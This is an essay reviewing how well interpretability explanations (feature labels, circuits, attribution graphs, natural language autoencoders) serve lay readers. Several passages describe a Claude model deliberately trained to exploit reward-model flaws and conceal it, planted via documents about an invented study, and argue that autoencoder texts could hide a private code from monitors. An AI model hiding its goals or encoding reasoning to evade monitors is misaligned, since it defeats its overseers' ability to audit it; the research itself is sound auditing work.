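Readers of an explanation usually see the label but not the examples. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested people in that position. They had trained a language model to write labels directly from a feature's direction in the network, starting with Neuronpedia's labels as training data. The model then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features, and a second model wrote short texts to fit each candidate. The researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the feature, trained the labelling model towards the labels whose texts produced stronger activations, and repeated the process.

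In the human test, annotators saw a label and two texts. One text strongly activated the feature, and the other was similar in meaning but did not activate it. The annotators had to say which text activated the feature, without knowing where the label came from. This is harder than telling an active text from a random one, because a label that is too broad will fit both texts. The test used three annotators, 50 features and labels from five sources, including Activation Oracles, a method that trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing, with chance at 0.5.

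| Source of label | Average right out of 50 | Total right out of 150 | Recognised (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 131 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 122 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 112 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 95 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 93 | 24% |

With Neuronpedia's default labels, which an older and smaller OpenAI model wrote, annotators got 31 right, little better than the 25 expected from guessing. Clues in the texts themselves should have raised the scores for all five sources, so this low score limits how much of SAEExplainer's result could come from such clues, unless the bad labels actively misled people. A condition with shuffled labels would have measured the effect of these clues directly.

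He et al. do not say whether the three annotators they recruited were students, colleagues or members of the public, and they report no individual scores or measure of agreement. The result therefore can't serve as evidence about either lay people or specialists.

Three people can still show that one set of labels is better than another on these features. SAEExplainer and Neuronpedia's default differ by 25 percentage points. By a rough calculation, that is about three standard errors even if we treat the three annotators as one person answering 50 questions, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The gap between SAEExplainer and Claude is only about one and a half standard errors, even if all 150 answers were independent, so the human test does not establish which of those two writes better labels.

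Three people are too few to show how much readers differ. An average of 43.67 could come from scores of 43, 44 and 44, or from 50, 50 and 31. In the second case, one of the three did no better with the new labels than the group did with Neuronpedia's. For a question about non-specialists, the difference between those two cases matters more than the average.

People can also match a label to the right text by its words alone, without understanding it. One Neuronpedia label reads "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", which a lay reader can roughly follow. SAEExplainer's label for the same feature refers to the Dart programming language, its "dart:core" library and the "Zone" class. In an automatic check, texts written from SAEExplainer's label activated the feature strongly, while texts written from Neuronpedia's did not activate it at all, so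 SAEExplainer's label is clearly more accurate. But someone who has never heard of Dart could pick the right text by looking for the word "dart" and still have no idea what the feature is about.

A two-choice test could separate the two abilities by using texts that activate the feature but share no distinctive words with its label. For a feature about inflation, the text might describe a shopper whose usual basket costs more every month. A feature may respond only to particular words, so the experimenter would first have to check that it is active on the reworded text.

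### Why the strongest examples are too easy

Many studies with people have used a simpler procedure, in which raters see a label and the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, then judge how well the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that this measures only recall (the share of activating inputs that fit the label) and leaves out precision (the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron).

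Suppose a feature is active on 20 of 1,000 texts. Those 20 are all about tennis, and 200 of the 1,000 are about sport. The label "sport" fits every active text, so its recall is 100%, and raters who see only those texts have no reason to mark it down. The label "written in English" would also have 100% recall. But the precision of "sport" is only 10%, because the feature is active on just 20 of the 200 texts about sport. A reader who used the label to predict the feature would usually be wrong about texts on football or rowing. Showing raters only the strongest examples also hides the feature's weaker responses.

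Oikarinen and colleagues instead use the correlation between the label and the activation across all inputs. In the tennis example, if the feature is treated as either on or off, the label "sport" has a correlation of 0.29 with it. The label "tennis" has a correlation of 0.89 if it fits the 20 active texts and five others. Raters who see only active texts could not tell these two labels apart.

Oikarinen and colleagues studied two vision models, which classify photographs, so the raters looked at pictures instead of text. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, received a label and 15 images and selected the images that contained what the label described. The researchers then compared these selections with the neuron's activations, so the workers were in effect making forward predictions without knowing it. Having three people check every image would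 have cost about $600 per label. Instead, the researchers had workers check 90 images per label, favouring those most likely to affect the result and correcting the calculation for the uneven choice. This and a better way of combining answers cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

In a pilot with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of the workers' answers were wrong. This is a problem because most concepts are rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a worker with this error rate will correctly select about nine of them and wrongly select about 129 of the others, so only 6% of the selected images will contain a lizard.

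Oikarinen and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule. If each worker errs independently 13% of the time, then

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes answers − no answers)

With a prior probability of 1%, one yes raises the probability to 6%, two to 31% and three to 75%, so considerable doubt remains even when three workers all see a lizard. These figures hold only if mistakes are random. If a label misleads everyone in the same way, adding workers will not help.

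In the full study, the best of five labelling methods reached average correlations of only 0.18 on one model and 0.15 on the other when the researchers used only the workers' answers, without a computer's guess about each image. Worker errors probably lowered these figures. Two methods that used large language models did worse than the best method and no better overall than an older, simpler one. The researchers suggest that the labels from these two methods were too specific because the models that wrote them had seen only the strongest examples. The same problem could affect SAEExplainer's result, since all the active texts in its human test were strong examples.

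The rate could well be higher than 13% in tests with text, because reading a passage takes longer than glancing at a photograph, and a label about grammar is harder to apply than "lizard". Experimenters need to estimate the rate, for example by including some questions with labels known to be right, so that they don't mistake careless answers for bad labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts for the latter. This preference is a bias if the purpose is to find the most accurate label, but a test of which labels lay people can use should measure the workers' difficulty with technical ones.

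### How many neurons have one job

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* drew attention with a much more optimistic figure. It argued that researchers had been wrong to think of single neurons as hopeless mixtures. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative directions of its activation. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

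The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits" by the researchers, and at least part of the judging was automatic. For instance, a tool assigned unrelated jobs to a neuron that responds to text about the *Titanic*. A closer look showed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Such corrections may well be right, but they depend on a specialist's knowledge of how neurons work. The audits examined how many jobs a neuron has, not whether an untrained person can tell what the job is.

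A lay reader would probably agree with the verdicts for some neurons. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and most people would see the connection. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one idea that has branched, but someone who saw only the finished neuron's examples might reasonably see two separate ideas.

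Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak a response has to be before it is ignored, and on what counts as "one thing". Cammarata does not attach much importance to the exact number, and included it because early reviewers wanted one. An intruder test with lay participants would answer the question more reliably, because participants would only have to find the passage that doesn't belong, and nobody would have to decide how many things a neuron responds to.

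A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces the judgement with a measurement, but it doesn't test lay readers either. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a different Qwen model, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison, as it was in the automatic scores for SAE features. Tigges and colleagues also point out that responses that look unrelated at first may turn out to share a pattern once one understands the computation they support. Lay readers don't have that understanding, so they might miss the pattern.

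### From a feature to an answer

Like simulation, detection and fuzzing, matching tests cover only what makes a feature or neuron active. People who ask why a chatbot gave a certain answer want to know how that activity affected the answer, but a reader can answer every matching question correctly without knowing this.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. A reader could use that description to pick out the right texts and still be unable to say why the model answered "John". An intruder test might class the neuron as meaningless because passages about passwords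 and passages about the Gospels have little in common, even though one word describes the neuron's effect on the answer in both cases.

The gap may widen late in a model, where it forms its answer. He and colleagues used language models to score their labels at five depths of Gemma 2 9B. Towards the end of the network, the labels still scored above 80% for describing what activates a feature, but they became steadily worse at describing the feature's effect on what the model writes.

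Even a label that covers both sides describes only one part among many. Tigges and colleagues could switch off about 92% of the neuron activations they studied with only a small loss in the model's accuracy, but that still left 320 neurons active per token in every layer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply covering 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A reader who understood every neuron's label would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce the answer.

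## Turning a circuit diagram into sentences

A circuit is an account of how a model's parts combine to produce one behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence. Researchers usually present it as a diagram with pages of commentary. A writer who explains it to a lay reader in a sentence or two has to decide what to leave out.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

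Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and the circuit contains 26. They summarise what these 26 heads do in three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that has appeared twice, and output the remaining name. In their full account, they sort the heads into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Role in the example |
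|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | Copy the name they attend to, "Mary", into the answer |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers stop working |
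| Negative name mover | Push against "Mary", possibly as a hedge against mistakes |

To test the circuit, the researchers "knocked out" every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes any information about which name is repeated. They then measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In the whole model this difference averaged 3.56, which means the model gave "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that average, so it kept 87% of the difference.

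An expert's account also includes what went wrong. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether both got worse by the same amount. For some sets of heads, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. The researchers also don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers, the model's other main components, contribute.

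Still, the account led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something to someone, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. A lay reader who understood the three steps could have predicted this difference without knowing what an attention head is.

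### Translating the circuit into English

Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, tried to automate the translation. The project, part of a master's thesis, used 50 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. For each one, a program swapped the names, ran the model on the altered sentence, and then restored the original output of one head at a time. The importance of a head is the share of the original logit difference (LD) that comes back:

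effect = (LD after restoring the head − LD with names swapped) / (original LD − LD with names swapped)

The original difference averaged 3.36, and the swapped difference averaged −3.53. The most important head, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), had an effect of 17.4%, so restoring it alone would move the difference from −3.53 to about −2.3. Mahale kept the top six heads, whose effects add up to 61.4%. That total may count some influence twice, because the S-inhibition heads on the list work through the name movers, which are also on the list.

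The pipeline then produced two kinds of explanation. One used a fixed template, giving the reason for "Mary" as "because L9H9 and L9H6 attend to it with high attention". For the other, a language model received the measurements and wrote that L9H9 directs 66.5% of its attention to Mary and just 7.0% to John, which identifies Mary as the recipient.

Mahale measured faithfulness by sufficiency, the share of the logit difference that the cited heads contribute, and comprehensiveness, the share that disappears when those heads are knocked out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

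| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six circuit heads | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Heads chosen by attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale emphasises that the circuit heads beat the attention baseline by 75% on F1. But they beat random heads by only 0.4 points, and knocking out random heads did more damage than knocking out the circuit heads. The sufficiency score is also hard to reconcile with the total of 61.4%. It was exactly 100% for all 50 sentences, which suggests the program capped higher values, though the paper does not mention a cap.

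An explanation with low comprehensiveness can still be true, because backup heads can hide the effect of removing a real cause. Mahale also found almost no correlation between comprehensiveness and the model's confidence (r = 0.009), so a confident answer doesn't indicate that the explanation covers most of the mechanism.

These scores apply to the list of heads and would be the same however the sentence described them. "The model chose Mary because a head attended to Mary" doesn't explain why the head attended to Mary. The S-inhibition heads explain this, and two of them are among Mahale's six, but neither sentence mentions them. The claim that the head identifies Mary as the recipient is also doubtful. If GPT-2 had identified who was receiving the drink, a remark about Mary's good day should not have changed its answer so often.

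Mahale's quality score rewards the wrong things for a lay reader. An explanation earns one point each for naming specific heads, giving attention percentages, stating the prediction, naming the indirect object and naming the subject. In the example, the third and fourth points are both for the word "Mary". The model-written explanations averaged 99% and the templates 60%. The sentence "John comes up twice, so the model answers with the other name, Mary" would also score only 60%, although it is the only one of the three explanations that gives the reason for the choice.

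Mahale did not ask anyone to read the explanations, and lists this as one of the study's limitations. The study's 50 sentences would not have made a useful forward-prediction test, because GPT-2 completed all of them correctly, so readers could have got full marks without an explanation.

### Agents that explain circuits

Other researchers use AI agents that run experiments on a circuit as well as describe it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called HyVE, which examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, forms a hypothesis about its role, and writes and runs code to test the hypothesis. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to three in all.

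Khan and colleagues tested the agent on 84 small networks built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so they knew each component's true role. Two language models scored the agent's descriptions against the true ones, and the lower score counted. The best versions of HyVE described the overall task correctly 83% of the time, but descriptions of single components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. People also scored a sample of the answers, and the language models' scores agreed with theirs fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 for components and 0.8 for tasks).

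Success on these small networks did not always carry over to an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, and three people graded the results. The agent described eight components correctly when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions in the main test, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

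Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object circuit out of their test because a model's training data may have included descriptions of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the circuit's heads and their roles from memory, and that GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized them. Published labels for heads can be wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head in another model a "previous-token" head, but it gave most of its attention to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts.

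The same paper proposes an alternative check that needs no answer key. It swaps the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and looks at whether the model's output changes. This tests whether an agent has grouped the heads sensibly, but not whether its description of the group is right. The human markers in Khan's study read the descriptions, but they compared them with a reference answer. None of this work tests whether someone without training could learn anything from the descriptions.

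### What the Dallas story leaves out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied a related method to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A one-sentence explanation is that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Most people who know the geography would understand this at once.

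The story comes from an attribution graph, a diagram in which the boxes are features and the arrows show how strongly each feature affects others on that one prompt. The researchers lose information at every stage of making one:

- They first replace the model's MLP layers with a network of up to 30 million features that imitates them. The graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the imitation gets wrong, and nobody can interpret these.
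- They take the attention patterns as given. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.
- They prune the graph. According to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the boxes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. It often leaves hundreds of boxes and tens of thousands of arrows.
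- They group similar features by hand and give each group a short label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

The one-line story then omits most of what remains in the graph. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features that bypass Texas. One feature makes the answer "Austin" less likely, and one of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's law and government.

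The story still describes something real. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals. But the story leaves out the shortcut, which matters for testing readers. Suppose a quiz asks whether the model worked out the answer in two steps or took a shortcut. A reader who knows only the story will say two steps, and an answer key based on the story would mark that correct, even though the graph shows both.

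Lindsey and colleagues write that "there is almost always more to the mechanism than the narratives we use". They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They report that the main mechanisms can stand out within ten minutes "to a trained eye", and that understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post, reports that annotating the Dallas example by hand took several days.

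Language models can now do much of the grouping and labelling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model grouped the features for 100 prompts about capitals and found the intermediate step in 97. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine labels for the Dallas type of question in Llama 3.1 8B. The two described what activates a group of features about equally well (0.78 and 0.77), but the machine labels better described the group's effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65). These scores come from a simulator, as in the automatic scoring of single features, so as evidence about lay readers they have the same limits.

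### Whether short, true explanations exist

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that better tools will close the gap between the graph and the written explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. Shortening the explanation loses the edge cases, where the risks often lie. The objection would also apply to natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation directly into prose.

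*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a formal version of the argument. It measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an error-free explanation would compute the same outputs as the model and therefore have the same complexity. The theorem does not establish how many errors there must be or whether they would matter to anyone.

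The indirect-object circuit counts against the broadest form of this argument. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, yet three short steps give the right answer for over 99% of the test sentences. These steps could not replace GPT-2, because they cover only one of the many things it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about explaining a whole model, so it does not rule out short explanations of single behaviours.

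Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the circuit reproduces GPT-2's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In the rest, the circuit gave the right name when GPT-2 did not. Mistakes tend to occur when the model only slightly favors one name over another, so any approximation might change the answer. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close.

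Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the missing mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to the diagram. On new sentences, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. But the diagram had to become much larger to cover most of the errors, which occurred in fewer than one in a hundred sentences, and nobody has shown that the additions can be described in a sentence or two.

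Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they say the field has to assume if its explanations are to succeed. The strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which cannot be translated into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture, offer no argument that it is true, and leave the class of systems to be defined later.

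The circuit gives the conjecture some support, since its main ideas (a name, a repetition, a copy) are all familiar. However, Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple procedure could solve it, and the Dallas example comes from the quarter of prompts that worked. Cases selected this way are evidence that some mechanisms are understandable, but we can learn little from them about what share are. Even if the strong principle were true, it would guarantee little for lay readers, because it allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools. A mechanism could meet that standard and still be incomprehensible to a patient who reads one paragraph about it.

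Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give the main reply to the demand for a complete explanation. They argue that what makes an explanation good depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do, and they quote a maxim from Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." On this view, the three steps are a good answer to "Why Mary and not John?" They also help with "How could I trick it?", because they imply that repeating both names might work. They are useless for "When will it make a mistake on an ordinary sentence?", because on such sentences the steps always produce the right name.

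This reply resolves only part of the dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that safety guarantees may need much more precise explanations than crude adjustments do, and safety is what Hendrycks and Hiscott care about most. The reply also depends on readers knowing which questions an explanation can answer. Readers cannot tell from "John comes up twice, so the model answers with the other name" that the explanation does not cover the model's ordinary mistakes, and a figure like "66.5% attention" may make an explanation look more complete than it is. A writer could state the limit, for example "This does not explain the roughly one sentence in a hundred that the model gets wrong." A test could measure whether lay readers understand that limit.

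## Explanations that a model writes in plain English

Someone has to name a feature or turn a circuit diagram into sentences. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduces a method for training one language model to describe another's activations directly in English. Non-specialists can read these descriptions but may not understand them.

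### From numbers to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and estimates the original activation from them. As with an SAE, training minimises the average squared error between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the best reconstructions. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, and this method doesn't require one.

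The researchers report the quality of the round trip as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean *h*‖²)

An NLA that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and an NLA handled four of them like this:

| Activation *h* | Reconstruction *ĥ* | Squared error |
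|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| (0, −1) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 |

The average error is 0.3. The mean activation is (0, 0), and every activation has a squared distance of 1 from it, so the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This calculation does not include the English text. If the second activation came from a passage about tennis and the verbalizer described a cake recipe, the error would still be 0 as long as the reconstructor turned that description into (0, 1).

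The objective doesn't require readable text either. In early experiments, some NLAs began to produce gibberish while their FVE went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both models a "warm start" before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes short notes on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the notes. During the main training, they also apply a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it would have made just after the warm start.

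The readable style therefore comes from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The penalty preserves that style but does not depend on whether the content is true. Writing quality still declined steadily during training, and the full output is harder to read than the excerpts Anthropic shows the public. One passage about a children's rhyme opens with "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern", and another refers to the "final token", a term few lay readers would know.

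### What researchers have learned from the texts

The best-known example is a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break before that line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

To test whether this text reflected something that affected the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction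 had no effect on Opus 4.6. The experiment shows that the text reflected something with a causal role in the rhyme, but not that it described that role completely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how informative the texts were in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. For example, the texts could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original conversation would probably do well on all five tests, so the results do not show that the texts add anything to what the conversation already provides.

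Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an NLA can reveal less to a stronger model on these questions.

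The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Auditors had to discover the common cause of its odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

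This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It raised the success rate of auditors who could search all of the training data, but didn't help those who could search only the data from the first stage of training, where they often found the fake study almost immediately. The auditors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 working as an agent, not people, and another Claude model graded their reports. The result shows that a language model can use these texts, but not whether people can, and the automatic scores for feature labels have the same limitation.

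### Right themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs confabulate, producing fluent but false statements. They had a language model check claims about the input text, where the truth is known. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report that for Opus 4.6 the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. The explanation for a passage on Korean history included a specific chronicle that was not in the passage. The explanation for the carrot couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

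The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by adding a short final phase with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. Such texts might mislead a lay reader less often, but the reader would also learn less from them.

Zhang and Turner then tested what happens when the warm start is false. They asked Claude to write nonsense related to each snippet and trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on the results. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Both NLAs were small and made far fewer true claims than Anthropic's, but the comparison shows that the reconstruction score depends little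 on whether the claims are true. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61) than either.

One reason may be that a few correct words are enough for a good score. Both of Zhang and Turner's NLAs usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and an NLA trained to write only about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims in another NLA's texts with false ones and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive, but the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

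### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than false details. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second half explains what the state does. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation, regardless of whether the claim was true. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

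Experiments on a circuit can test an explanation of it. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped "Texas" features for "California" ones, the model could have kept answering "Austin", which would have been evidence against their explanation. A good reconstruction doesn't test an explanation in this way.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a mathematical version of the argument. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *s* any consistent way of swapping one text for another. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

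(*R* ∘ *s*⁻¹) ∘ (*s* ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*

and the score stays exactly the same. An NLA could write "penalty" wherever it now writes "reward" without losing a point, and every human reader would be misled. Real NLAs do not seem to have gone far in this direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which would be surprising if the words carried a private code. But the equation shows that a high score could never rule such a code out.

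Denamganaï also tested how much the texts help someone tell truth from falsehood. A language model read an NLA's text about a conversation, then had to pick the one true account of that conversation from a list. The false accounts differed from the true one in one or two claims. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that comes from having the right text rather than one from another conversation:

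gain = (score with the right text − score with a shuffled text) / (1 − score with a shuffled text)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was about 25%. A reader given the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. The NLA's text was much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an account came from than for describing the conversation. The reader scored 0.857 on identification for Qwen, where guessing would score about 0.5.

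A second experiment came closer to what Šekrst and Geld have in mind. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï asked each question again without the hint to tell when the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could partly distinguish these cases from the others, so the activations contained some information about the hint's effect. But none of the 465 NLA texts mentioned a hint, which is the kind of fact a user wants when asking "Why did it say that?" The experiment covered only two fairly small models and one position in the text.

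### How far the safeguards help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already answer this objection in the original paper. They do not treat a good reconstruction as proof, and they advise reading the texts for themes rather than single claims, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and confirming important findings by other methods.

This has worked well. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, the model ignored a tool's wrong result and reported its own correct one, 491. An attribution graph supported the NLA's account that the model had worked out the answer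 beforehand.

Reading for themes is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. About a third of the claims about themes lacked support in the text, even though the researchers could simply read that text. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about a model's internal workings.

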